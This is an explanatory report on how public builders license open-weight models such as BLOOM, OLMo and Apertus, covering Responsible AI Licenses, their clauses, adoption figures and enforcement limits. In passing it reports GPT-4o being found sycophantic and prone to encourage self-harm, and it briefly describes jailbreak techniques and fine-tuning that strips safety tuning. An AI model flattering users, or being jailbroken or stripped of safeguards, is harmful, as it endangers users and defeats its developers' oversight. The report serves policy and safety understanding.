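# Licensing, Use Restrictions and Safety Practice in Publicly Built Open Models

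## How a public builder releases a model, and what it can still control afterwards

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its weights, a file of billions of numbers called parameters, store what it learned in training. Companies build most of the models that people use, but universities, public research centers, nonprofits and publicly funded consortia also build them, and often publish the weights for anyone to download. Models from these groups are called publicly built models.

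BigScience, an international research workshop, released BLOOM in 2022. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit, develops the OLMo model family. Switzerland's two federal universities of technology, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with the national supercomputing center, CSCS, and trained it on the center's Alps machine in Lugano, according to the center's notice of version 1.5 (CSCS, 2026). *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026) put Apertus at more than four million downloads after its first year. The group of public builders is still growing, and in September 2026 IFM, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, released six models of up to 375 billion parameters, according to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*.

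The word "open" can mean several things when applied to these models. A model has open weights when others can download the trained parameters and run them, even if the builder does not release the data and code. A fully open model also comes with its training code and its training data, or the means to rebuild that data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as open-weight models, and puts BLOOM in a separate row because BigScience also published data and code but restricted how the model could be used.

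The extra material matters for safety research. Ai2 and the Apertus team publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how training changes models, included OLMo and Apertus models because their checkpoints made it possible to follow a change from one stage of training to the next. If a builder releases only the final weights, outsiders can test only the finished model.

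### From data to a tuned model

Work on a model starts with pretraining data, typically trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words). The builder has the most control at this stage because it decides what the model learns from. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point to evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that developers struggle to remove it later. Mistakes in data selection can also be slow to fix, because a bad filter may be discovered only at the end of a long training run, and the builder may then have to train again. Builders also select data for reasons other than safety. According to the model's download page, Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the Apertus team tried to honor data owners' opt-outs, even retroactively.

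Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it but has not yet been trained to answer questions or refuse them. The size of the training run also has a legal consequence. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations) belongs to its systemic-risk class, which is meant for the most capable systems. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For the larger Apertus 1.5, with 70 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, that gives roughly 7 × 10^24 FLOP, a little below the threshold.

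The builder then trains the base model further to make it useful in conversation. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and receives a score for each. Safety tuning is the part of this training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests or handle them more safely.

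Post-training can make a model much safer. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared twelve published checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. On SORRY-Bench, a test made of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, while the final Instruct model, which is tuned for chat, did so 3.9% of the time. On a second test, AILuminate, the rate fell from 35.4% to 9.8%. The Instruct model was safest immediately after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Direct preference optimization (DPO) then raised the unsafe rate, and reinforcement learning reversed only part of that increase on SORRY-Bench.

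As part of its fully open release, Ai2 publishes the base Olmo model alongside the tuned ones, so a person who wants an Olmo without refusals can use the base model rather than remove them from a tuned one. Ai2 can recommend a checkpoint, but it cannot control which one people run.

### Testing

Before release, the builder tests the model with fixed sets of questions and by red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make it behave harmfully. Red-teamers often use jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a safety-tuned model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. They may put a request in cipher, translate it into a language that was rare in the training data, or break it into harmless-looking steps.

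Testers often report the result as an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests the model complies with. If a model complies with 30 of 200 harmful requests, the rate is 15%, and a lower rate is safer. With only 200 requests, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, so a rival model at 18% is not clearly worse. The rate also depends on the attack as well as the model. The same 200 requests wrapped in good jailbreaks could easily produce a much higher rate, so comparing one builder's results on plain requests with another's on jailbreaks would be meaningless. Some builders also reverse the scale. Ai2's technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) gives safety scores on which 1 is perfect.

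A good score on a safety evaluation is limited evidence that a model is safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that finding no problem does not show that risk is low, particularly when a red team has had little access or money, and that results vary with the team's makeup and the number of attack rounds. A builder that repeatedly uses one set of tests to guide training may also fit the model to those tests, so Ai2 added four safety evaluations to the set it had consulted during training.

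An attacker who has a model's weights can retrain it, so a realistic safety test of an open-weight model should include retraining. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release.

### License, contract and use policy

Once the model is finished, the builder decides the terms on which others may have it. Three legal instruments are involved, and people often confuse them.

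A copyright owner can stop others from copying a work, and a copyright license sets the conditions under which the owner allows it. Because copyright attaches to the work, those conditions can apply to someone who got the file third-hand and never agreed to anything. An acceptable use policy is a set of rules that a downloader or user accepts separately from the license, usually by clicking a button. Its force comes from that agreement, so like any contract, it binds only the people who entered into it.

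Apertus is released under the Apache 2.0 license together with an acceptable use policy. A commenter in *Apertus*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, pointed out that someone who has accepted both may pass the unmodified model on under Apache 2.0, and that the next person then has to comply only with that license, not the policy.

Licenses have a weakness too, because they may depend on a copyright that doesn't exist. *Licensing Machine Learning models*, a chapter in The Turing Way, a handbook on research practice, explains that whether weights can have copyright at all is an open question. American copyright protects human authorship and excludes methods and mathematical principles, while weights are produced by an automated process. Many organizations take the risk of assuming that copyright applies. If courts decide otherwise, model licenses would presumably be enforceable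 only as contracts, and would be much harder to enforce against someone who received the weights third-hand.

The terms of model licenses differ mainly in whether they restrict use. A permissive license, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, allows any use and requires little beyond attribution and notice. Other licenses contain behavioral-use clauses, which forbid specific uses of the model. Standard examples include harassing people, giving medical advice, and making fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights.

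Under the RAIL initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL*, a license that forbids certain uses of a model is a Responsible AI License, or RAIL, if it also requires anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to impose at least the same restrictions on the recipient. Lawyers call this requirement a flow-down. BLOOM carries a RAIL. An OpenRAIL is a RAIL that otherwise allows free use and redistribution. It lets a company sell a modified model on its own commercial terms, as long as the company passes on the list of forbidden uses. A license with use restrictions is not an open-source license under the Open Source Initiative's definition.

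Neither kind of license prevents anything by itself. A behavioral-use clause gives the builder grounds to act against a person who breaks it, but the builder must first find out about the breach.

### The download page and the hosts

Most builders post their weights on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models, where they can add gating, which requires users to log in, accept an agreement or get approval before downloading. To get Apertus 1.5, a user logs in, clicks to accept the license and the use policy, and provides an email address and username. This gives the builder a list of contacts and proof of agreement. A stricter gate could admit vetted researchers first and the public later, which would give the builder time to look for problems before committing to a public release. With either gate, anyone who has downloaded the weights can post a copy elsewhere, where the gate doesn't apply.

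According to the same download page, people may ask the Apertus team to delete personal data, and the team responds by updating its data filters and releasing new weights at least twice a year. Swiss AI "strongly" advises users to download the new version every six months, but it cannot stop anyone from running the old one.

Many people use the model through a host that runs it for them instead of downloading it. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) announced the organization as the official international deployer of Apertus, and Moneycab's *Proton will Apertus in seinen KI-Assistenten integrieren* names the telecoms company Swisscom and the cloud provider Infomaniak among the businesses that offer version 1.5. A host has powers that the builder has given up. It can see requests, close accounts, and install a guard model, which is a separate model that screens the main model's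 inputs and outputs. The builder may recommend or publish a guard model, but it cannot make a host use it, and anyone running the weights privately can switch it off. This is one reason Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI* argues against judging safety from the weights alone.

Hosts also know things about how models are used that builders do not. Proton, a Swiss privacy company, agreed to pass on anonymized feedback on Apertus from users who consent. According to Moneycab, this would be the research team's first voluntary feedback from practical use, about a year after the first release. A public builder can also host its own model. CSCS runs an Apertus service for its own users in Swiss academia, and it fully controls that one running copy.

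### After publication

Nobody can recall published weights. Hugging Face can delete a model's page, which deters casual users, but copies people have already downloaded keep working. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model it served from its own computers, and outside testers found it sycophantic and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published later that year and which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

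Later training by others can undo a model's safety tuning. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), researchers have reversed even techniques designed to resist such tampering by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Fine-tuning for an innocent purpose can also weaken refusals. Evidence from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) suggests that removing dangerous material from the training data before pretraining holds up better against later training.

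Frontier developers (companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) mostly avoid both problems by keeping their best weights private. Customers' software sends requests through an application programming interface (API) to the model, which runs on machines the company controls.

| What the developer may want to do | Model served through an API | Published weights |
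|---|---|---|
| See how people use the model | It can log and scan requests | It learns only what hosts and users choose to tell it |
| Block a harmful request | Trained refusals, plus filters on its own servers | Trained refusals, until someone removes them |
| Repair a fault | One change reaches every user | It posts new weights, and each user decides whether to switch |
| Cut off a user | It closes the account | It can refuse a new download, but the user's existing copy still runs |
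| Withdraw the model | It stops serving it | It can take down its own page |

These powers matter for policy because the companies' frontier safety frameworks, which are published rules that tie safeguards to measured dangerous capabilities, partly depend on them. A typical commitment is to monitor use in real time once a model can help novices make weapons, but a builder that has released the weights cannot do this.

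The controls in the API column do not work reliably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a project that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, and API users can sometimes fine-tune safeguards away too, if the company sells fine-tuning as a service. But the company can notice an attack, change the filter and close the account, while a public builder that hears of the same attack can only fix its next release.

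## BLOOM and the first Responsible AI License for a large language model

Researchers who wanted to share their work while keeping some control over it proposed writing use restrictions into AI licenses. Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022) argued for this approach in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, first circulated in 2020. Most of the eight were computer scientists at IBM, Microsoft or Northwestern University, and one worked at a law firm. Six belonged to the RAIL initiative, which had started in 2019 and had already released licenses of this kind for source code and finished software.

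Contractor and colleagues argue that a developer knows what data went into a model and how well it did in testing, but a stranger may reuse it in a very different setting. Similar image models can be used to look for tumors in mammograms, recognize faces, or spot people from an unmanned vehicle. They thought the existing remedies were weak. Companies had published many ethical guidelines, but nobody outside those companies enforced them, and legislation was slow. A developer could also withhold the model, as OpenAI did when it first released only a much smaller version of GPT-2, but then other researchers would lose access too.

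A license falls between publishing without conditions and not publishing. If a user breaks its conditions, the owner can sue for breach of contract, infringement, or both. Contractor and colleagues also expected licenses to work without lawsuits, because corporate legal departments review software terms before deployment and tend to avoid risk.

The paper's sample clauses are based on either ethical principles or a model's known defects. A ban on spreading propaganda, for example, is adapted from the Montreal Declaration on Responsible AI. Another clause concerns an image-captioning model that did badly in low light and named objects even when it had seen nothing like them in training, so the clause forbids using the model to identify things for people with impaired vision. Fixing a defect makes the clause based on it obsolete, but clauses based on principles stay relevant however good the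 model gets. BLOOM's license lists both kinds together without distinguishing them, which caused some of the trouble described below.

Contractor and colleagues acknowledged the difficulties. The license for JSON, a common data format, requires that "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil", and they observed that most users can persuade themselves that they comply. They also doubted that an independent developer could take on a large corporation in court.

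### How BigScience arrived at a license of its own

BigScience began with a grant of computing time on Jean Zay, a supercomputer funded by the French government. Hugging Face and language researchers in France started the project, and over 1,200 people from 38 countries eventually registered, though only a few hundred contributed directly to its releases. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting model, which has 176 billion parameters and was trained on 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. Training took about three and a half months on 384 graphics processors.

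The project's participants wanted people who had no part in building the model, including speakers of the languages it covered, to be able to examine it, which meant publishing the weights. They also wanted to discourage harmful uses, and the two aims conflicted. According to *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Talat and colleagues, 2022), they first discussed a non-commercial license. They dropped the idea because they could not define commercial use, and because whether a use was commercial often had little to do with its risk. The second reason is a good one, because a non-commercial license would stop a small company from selling translations but permit a harassment campaign not run for profit.

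BigScience therefore wrote its own license and dated it May 19, 2022, before the model was finished. Danish Contractor, the lead author of the 2020 proposal, helped write it. BigScience based the list of forbidden uses on the model card (the document that describes a model's purpose and limits), participants' opinions, scientific evidence, and the EU AI Act, which was still a draft. It cannot have used full test results for the finished model, because Jernite and colleagues still described the test suite as in development in late June.

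### What the license grants and what it covers

The BigScience (2022) license lets anyone reproduce, modify, distribute and sublicense BLOOM, free of charge, anywhere and forever. A company may host the model as a paid service or sell a modified version on its own terms. The license also grants patent rights, which end if the user sues anyone for patent infringement over the model.

The restrictions cover the model and its derivatives, which are defined broadly. Derivatives include every modified version of BLOOM, such as a fine-tuned one, and models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a second model to imitate the first. For example, a small model that a company trains on BLOOM's answers to a million questions contains none of BLOOM's weights, but it is still a derivative if the company's purpose was to make it perform like BLOOM. A program trained on the same answers to detect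 machine-written text is probably not a derivative, since it doesn't do what BLOOM does.

The license also depends most on contract when it is applied to distillation. The company in this example has copied no weights into its new model, and BigScience claims no rights in BLOOM's output. BigScience's best argument would be that the company accepted the terms when it used BLOOM, but that argument is much weaker against someone who finds the million answers online.

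The restrictions leave out source code. BigScience had received much of its code under ordinary open-source terms, and it released its own under Apache 2.0. The training data is outside the license altogether. Someone who uses BigScience's code to train a new model from scratch therefore owes nothing under the thirteen restrictions, which later versions of the license letter from (a) to (m):

- Two are general. Users may not break any applicable law (a), or exploit or harm minors (b).
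- Three concern deception. Users may not spread verifiably false information in order to harm others (c), generate or spread text without a clear notice that a machine wrote it (e), or impersonate others (g).
- Two protect individuals from exposure and abuse. They forbid generating or spreading personal information that could be used to harm someone (d), and defaming, disparaging or harassing people (f).
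- Three concern the treatment of groups. They forbid discrimination or harm based on people's social behavior or personality (i), exploiting a group's vulnerabilities to distort its members' behavior harmfully (j), and discrimination based on legally protected characteristics (k).
- Three concern high-stakes fields. They forbid fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights or create binding obligations (h), medical advice and the interpretation of medical results (l), and generating information for use in justice, policing, immigration or asylum (m).

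The clauses differ in what someone would have to prove to show a breach. Clause (c) depends on the user's purpose. Clauses (i) and (k) also apply to uses that discriminate unintentionally, so an employer whose BLOOM-based screening tool favors men is in breach. Clauses (e) and (l) require neither a bad purpose nor a bad effect. No clause names malware or weapons, so the ban on unlawful use has to cover them.

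Under Clause 6, BigScience claims no rights in the model's outputs, but users are accountable for them and may not use them in ways the license forbids. A person who generates an insulting text with BLOOM and mails it to the victim a month later still breaks restriction (f).

Clauses 4 and 5 require anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to include the restrictions as an enforceable term in the agreement with the recipient, supply a copy of the license, and mark any files they changed. Offering the model through a website or an API counts as passing it on, so a chatbot operator must also bind its users to the restrictions.

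Clause 7 lets BigScience restrict misuse remotely and requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. The power to restrict misuse remotely has little effect on weights stored on someone else's computer. The license also has no clause that ends a user's rights for breaking the restrictions, whereas the sample license of Contractor and colleagues let the owner cancel the agreement and demand every copy back.

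### A clinic, a triage model and a second firm

Suppose a clinic downloads BLOOM and fine-tunes it on old patient inquiries so that people can use it to find out how urgently they need care. The clinic then sells the model to a firm that runs a medical chat service.

The license binds the clinic to BigScience from the start. Fine-tuning counts as use under clause 5, and the new triage model is a derivative, so all thirteen restrictions apply to it. Telling a patient to go to the emergency room is medical advice, which restriction (l) forbids, with no exception for clinics or for advice that a doctor checks first. The clinic breaches the license when it gives patients the model's advice, and arguably earlier, when it fine-tunes the model for that purpose. If the clinic used the model to refuse someone care they were legally entitled to, with no human involved in the decision, it would also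 breach restriction (h).

The clinic may sell the model at any price, but its contract with the firm must contain the restrictions, and it must hand over the license and mark the files it changed. The contract is odd because the clinic is selling a triage model while forbidding the firm to use it for triage. The clinic can't waive the ban, because it can't grant broader permission than it received.

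The firm then has obligations to the clinic under their contract and to BigScience under the license that permits it to copy and run the model. It must also bind its own customers by including the license's use restrictions in its terms of service. These terms have to cover a patient who types symptoms into the chat window, because that patient is using the model, but not one who only talks to a nurse, even if the nurse has the model open on a screen.

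If the clinic leaves the restrictions out of the contract, it breaks clause 4. The firm then hasn't promised the clinic that it will follow them, and may never have seen BigScience's terms. BigScience could still claim that the firm copied the weights without permission, but only if copyright covers weights, which is uncertain.

The firm could lawfully use the same model to draft appointment letters, as long as each letter carries a notice that a machine wrote it. Or the clinic could ask for an exception. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, an article on the successor to BLOOM's license, invites users who think a restricted use is harmless to ask the licensor for separate permission. BLOOM's named licensor is "the participants of BigScience", which covers a very large number of people.

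### Objections to the wording

One researcher objected to the license's requirement to label machine-written text. Yjernite had invited comments on Hugging Face in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*. A user called murawaki replied that he worked on linguistic steganography, which hides a secret message inside ordinary-looking text. Language models are good at producing such text, and the technique might one day help people get around censorship, but a notice that a machine wrote the text would alert the censor. Murawaki thought the clause threatened the research field if it came into wide use. A BigScience member thanked him and promised to discuss the point with the others.

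BigCode, a later project, limited the notice requirement to text that someone places in a public context. A person who drafts a private email with the model therefore doesn't need to include a notice, as they would under BLOOM's wording. The change doesn't help murawaki much, since a hidden message may well have to be sent in public. The people who adapted the license for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, removed the clause entirely, according to the RAIL Initiative's *FAQ*.

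The medical clause is also too broad. A model that invents facts is a poor source of medical advice, so the restriction makes sense for a patient who asks BLOOM about chest pain. But it also covers a doctor who uses a carefully tested derivative to get a second reading of a blood test. The RAIL Initiative replies that a user who has fixed a limitation can show the licensor the changes and ask for a new license. This is workable for one hospital with a responsive licensor, but much less so for thousands of users. BigCode's license instead narrows the clause to forbid only medical advice or interpretation meant to replace a professional's, which would allow the doctor's use.

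Clause (m), on justice and immigration, covers more than its examples, which are about predicting that someone will commit fraud or another crime. It forbids generating information for use in an asylum process, which would seem to include a charity using BLOOM to translate an applicant's statement. BigCode narrowed this clause to fully automated decisions. It also loosened clause (h), which in BigCode's version concerns automated decisions made without a notice that a machine made them. The wording is ambiguous, and a company could read it as permission to make harmful automated decisions about people's rights as long as it labels them as automated.

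Supporters of open source have the more basic objection that the Open Source Definition does not allow a license to discriminate against fields of endeavor, so a license that forbids medical use fails however well the clause is drafted. The rule exists so that a company can build on open-source software without asking whether its business is an approved one, and can combine many components without comparing lists of forbidden uses. Use restrictions also carry over to derived models, so a developer who fine-tunes BLOOM cannot publish the result under plain Apache 2.0. Nobody can add such restrictions to code under version 3 of the GPL, a widely used license that requires people to pass on the same freedoms they received.

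The RAIL Initiative agrees, in capital letters in its FAQ, that these are not open-source licenses, though it still calls them open because they allow reuse, sale and adaptation. It compares the flow-down duty to the copyleft clauses of licenses like the GPL. The mechanism is similar, but a RAIL uses it to pass on prohibitions rather than freedoms. In *BigScience BLOOM Responsible AI License (RAIL) 1.0*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, BigScience defends its license by arguing that an open license does nothing to make the use of a model responsible.

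The two sides mostly agree about the facts but disagree about whether authors should keep some control over how their work is used. The open-source side is right that the restrictions are a burden, mostly on careful users, because they are the ones who read licenses. Whether that burden is justified depends on whether the clauses change what careless or malicious users do.

A smaller objection concerned the duty to use the latest version. BigScience had meant it for cases where a new release fixed a serious and dangerous failure. Users pointed out that the wording could require them to pay to adopt every update, even one that made the model worse. Several later licenses dropped the requirement.

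### From BLOOM's license to OpenRAIL-M and BigCode

After BLOOM's release, people kept asking whether they were allowed to redistribute it. They were, but the name "RAIL" did not make this clear, because Meta's license for OPT-175B also counted as a RAIL and permitted only research. The RAIL Initiative therefore added "Open" to the names of licenses that allow free use and redistribution, and letters to show what a license restricts: D for data, A for applications, M for models and S for source code.

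In August 2022, BigScience (2022) published the BigScience OpenRAIL-M, a general version of BLOOM's license that anybody could attach to a model. The terms hardly differ from the original, but they no longer apply only to BLOOM models, and the restrictions cover images and other content as well as text. The ban on impersonation is slightly looser, applying only when the person has not consented.

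BigCode made larger changes. Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow organized this project to build StarCoder, a model that writes code, and the project's license was ready by May 2023, according to the OECD's *BigCode OpenRAIL-M License Agreement*. Companies had been wary of the earlier text because their lawyers struggled to interpret the restrictions, and because the flow-down duty could force them to rewrite contracts that already contained similar terms, worded differently. BigCode set up a task force that tested clauses against real commercial contracts, as the OECD's *Using BigCode Open & Responsible AI License* (2023) describes.

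Clause 5.1 lets a company that shares the model either copy the restrictions as they stand or write similar ones that serve the same purpose. In BigCode's example, a firm that turns the model into a coding assistant may put the restrictions in the product's compliance documents, if its customer contracts require customers to follow those documents. This is convenient, but the wording can change as the model passes from one company to the next, and someone may later have to decide whether a rewritten restriction still serves the same purpose.

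| Subject | BLOOM's license (2022) | BigCode's license (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Passing on the restrictions | The same restrictions | The same restrictions, or similar ones with the same purpose |
| Documentation | No duty to pass on the model card | Sharers must pass on the model card and document their changes |
| Latest version | Users must make reasonable efforts to run it | No such duty |
| Copyright permission | Irrevocable | The word "irrevocable" is gone |
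| Malware | No specific clause | Forbidden |
| Personal information | Forbidden if it can be used to harm someone | Forbidden if the purpose is to harm someone |
| Impersonation | Forbidden | Forbidden if the purpose is to deceive |
| Discrimination | Forbidden if intended, or if it is the effect | Forbidden if intended |

In its explanation, BigCode mentions only the malware clause as a change to the list of forbidden uses, but several other clauses also became narrower, nearly always because they now require intent. The most important difference is in the last row of the table. The employer with the biased screening tool breaks BLOOM's license, but breaks BigCode's only if it meant to discriminate or if the tool is illegal where it operates.

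In other respects BigCode made the restrictions firmer. Its license makes compliance an express condition of the permission to copy, and states that it is both a copyright license and a contract. Users must also accept the agreement before getting the model, so BigCode has a contract with each of them whatever courts decide about copyright in weights.

### The safety work behind the license

BigScience's ethical charter came before the license. Its values include inclusivity, openness, reproducibility and responsibility. The charter helped participants choose which uses the license would forbid, but it did not bind anyone who downloaded the model.

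Participants from different working groups wrote BLOOM's model card together in live sessions, where they discussed what the model was for, what it was not for, and where it was likely to fail. These sessions produced many of the forbidden uses and also suggested which tests to run. BigScience planned to update the card as new results came in. It could add a limitation discovered in 2023 to the card, but that limitation would not become a restriction in the license, because the license's text is fixed.

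Testing for bias was harder than the participants had expected from earlier work. Jernite and colleagues report that existing tests were of limited use because they focused on English, suited only certain model designs, or did not clearly define bias. A stereotype familiar in France may mean nothing in Vietnam, so translating an English test is not enough. Jernite and colleagues also regarded such tests as "positive-only", able to reveal a bias but not to rule one out.

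BLOOM also handled some languages far better than others. Le Scao and colleagues scored its translations by their overlap with human ones, and English to French scored 45.0 while English to Yoruba scored 2.6. The license makes no distinction between the two, so a warning about poor Yoruba output could only come from the documentation.

BLOOM, a base model trained on 366 billion tokens, received no safety tuning. BigScience then made BLOOMZ by fine-tuning BLOOM on a large collection of tasks with written prompts. The fine-tuning used up to 13 billion more tokens, less than 4% of the original amount, and performance stopped improving after one to six billion. This training made the model better at doing what a prompt asked but was not meant to teach it when to refuse. The team also fine-tuned smaller versions for search and for comparing sentences, tasks unrelated to refusals.

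The model's training therefore did not reflect the thirteen restrictions. Someone who asked BLOOMZ for a harassing message would break clause (f), but BigScience had not trained the model to refuse. A company that wanted refusals had to add them itself, which the license allowed. The license also allowed anyone who received the company's version to train the refusals out, provided they kept to the permitted uses.

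## Whether use restrictions in model licenses are followed and enforced

BigScience turned its license into a reusable text, and tens of thousands of models are now released under it or a similar license. Researchers know much less about whether the restrictions change how people use those models.

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) is a study of the licenses' first years. Several of its twelve authors, including McDuff and Contractor, had already proposed such licenses and so want them to succeed.

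### Why developers choose these licenses

McDuff and colleagues interviewed four developers for half an hour each. All four had released a project under a responsible AI license in the previous two years, including language models, computer vision and robotics software. They wanted to share their work but worried about how people would use it. One found that Apache 2.0 was not "ML or LLM specific". A roboticist wanted terms prohibiting physical destruction, which other licenses lacked. Another interviewee said that adapting a license was "not our expertise" and would have taken resources the team didn't have.

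These interviews explain why a ready-made license is attractive, but they can't show whether it works. The interviewers spoke to nobody who had rejected such a license or received a model under one. They asked what the restrictions would achieve, but the paper reports no answers.

The study also sorted 77 clauses into 22 kinds of restriction. The clauses came from seven licenses, including BigScience's, Meta's for Llama 2, and one for a robotics platform called GRID. Almost all the licenses dealt with discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, and most dealt with privacy, but only some mentioned health or military uses. McDuff and colleagues concluded that so many overlapping licenses would confuse users, and proposed a standard set of core restrictions with optional additions.

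They later built a website that generates licenses this way, with ten mandatory clauses and fifteen optional ones. In its first fourteen months, people used it to create 308 licenses, most often for research use only. That shows some demand, although someone who generates a license may never attach it to anything.

### How many models carry use restrictions

In January 2024, 174,163 model repositories (the pages that hold a model's files) on Hugging Face stated a license. Of these, 41,700 (24.0%) had a Responsible AI License (RAIL), up from 209 in September 2022. McDuff and colleagues separately counted another 3,566 repositories under Meta's Llama 2 license, which also restricts use.

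The total is a weaker guide to developers' choices than it seems, because a great many of the models inherited their restrictions from Stable Diffusion. Its developers adopted a RAIL, and anyone who fine-tunes the model has to keep the restrictions. This is why image generators were the most common kind of model under these licenses. When McDuff and colleagues ranked licenses by downloads instead, RAILs came fourth, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons.

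*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, a 2025 follow-up by McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, covered 1.7 million repositories, of which almost 650,000 had licenses. It reports that 12.1% "of models" used RAILs and 61.5% used open-source licenses. These must be shares of the licensed repositories, because 61.5% of 1.7 million is over a million, more than the number that had any license. RAILs therefore applied to about 79,000 repositories, less than 5% of the total.

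The 2025 paper also uses the term RAIL more broadly, for any license with behavioral-use clauses. Its examples include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and several DeepSeek models alongside BLOOM. It does not list the license labels behind its 12.1% figure. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 114,797 models under licenses written specifically for machine learning, roughly 36,000 more than the 12.1% represents, in a slightly smaller pool. Either the 12.1% leaves out some company licenses, or Jewitt and colleagues' category includes some licenses that do not meet the other paper's definition of a RAIL.

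| Count | Repositories with a license | Share with restrictive model licenses | What the category includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDuff and colleagues, January 2024 | 174,163 | 24.0% (41,700) | RAILs, with Llama 2 counted separately |
| Jewitt and colleagues, April 2025 | 605,367 | 19.0% (114,797) | Licenses written for machine learning |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | Almost 650,000 | 12.1% (about 79,000) | By the paper's definition, any license with behavioral-use clauses |

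By either of the later counts, the number of restricted models has grown since January 2024, but their share has fallen. McDuff and colleagues describe this as increasing adoption, which is accurate for the number but not the share. Both later counts are now more than a year old.

The fall in share is probably due in part to the popularity of model families without use restrictions, such as Alibaba's Qwen and those of the French company Mistral. Some developers have also changed whether they restrict use. DeepSeek restricted use of its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT license. The developers of Stable Diffusion went from a RAIL to an open-source license and then back to a RAIL.

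### Restrictions that disappear downstream

The flow-down duty is supposed to keep the restrictions attached when somebody modifies a model or builds it into a product. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared the licenses of models on Hugging Face with those of the models they were derived from. When the two differed, the derived model's license was usually more permissive. By the paper's ranking, seven of the eight licenses that people most consistently moved away from were Gemma, Llama or OpenRAIL licenses. When people replaced Gemma's terms, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT.

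Some of these changes are probably mistakes by uploaders who picked a familiar label without reading the original license, but later users see the same permissive label whether or not the change was deliberate.

Jewitt and colleagues also traced models into the software that uses them. They searched GitHub, the code-sharing site, for programs that named any of 9,112 popular models, and checked that each program ran the model. This left 6,999 models in use across about 136,000 projects. When a model had a license written for machine learning, the project using it had a license of that type only 0.4% of the time. Most projects had a permissive license instead. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) puts the rate for the same step at 4.2%. The tenfold gap suggests that the result depends heavily on method, but even at the higher rate, more than 95% of restrictive licenses are not carried over.

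Neither figure measures the rate of lawbreaking. BLOOM's license doesn't cover source code, so a developer can put an MIT license on a program that fetches BLOOM from Hugging Face, where the model's own license is still attached. But anyone who runs the program as a public chatbot must bind its users to BLOOM's restrictions, which an MIT license doesn't do.

Developers also seem to ignore older and simpler conditions. In Jewitt and colleagues' data, only 6.7% of non-commercial licenses carried over from model to application. Their software could find a compatible license for 86.4% of the conflicts it detected in applications. Developers could therefore have avoided most of these conflicts by choosing a different license, which makes carelessness a better explanation than defiance.

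### What enforcement would require

In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell gives an example in which BigScience releases a model, a company called OtherCorp improves it, and a stranger uses OtherCorp's version to harass someone online. The license forbids harassment, and OtherCorp has passed the restriction on as it should.

Before a license can be enforced, someone has to notice the breach. The victim sees abusive messages but cannot tell whether a model wrote them, let alone which one. BigScience cannot see the misuse because the stranger runs the model on his own computer. McDuff and colleagues (2025) point out that code scanners can detect that a project includes a restricted model but are much less useful for finding out what the project does with it. Clauses that depend on intent, as several in BigCode's license do, are even harder for outsiders to check.

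A company that hosts its own model can enforce use restrictions much more easily than one that releases the weights. When a political action committee used OpenAI's model to build an imitation of Dean Phillips, an American presidential candidate, OpenAI banned the developer's account without needing a court or anyone's cooperation.

#### Who could sue

Even if the victim identifies the model, someone must have the right to enforce the restrictions. The flow-down duty makes them "an enforceable provision" of each recipient's agreement, but Mitchell observes that the license never specifies who may enforce them. By default, the parties to a contract can enforce it, so OtherCorp could sue the stranger. A copyright owner can sue for infringement, so BigScience might have a claim over its original weights, and OtherCorp over its changes.

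The victim of a prohibited use has the best reason to sue but the weakest legal position, because she neither signed the license nor owns any rights in the model. She would have to persuade a court that the contract was meant to benefit people like her. When Mitchell wrote, the Software Freedom Conservancy was trying to make that kind of argument against Vizio. It had bought the company's televisions and was suing for source code that it believed an open-source license entitled buyers to receive.

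OtherCorp may prefer to do nothing. Under the license, it must "require" its users to comply, and Mitchell thinks a lawyer could argue either way about whether that obliges it to sue them. If OtherCorp doesn't act, it is equally unclear whether BigScience could sue OtherCorp. For BLOOM, someone would also have to work out which of BigScience's many participants can bring a case.

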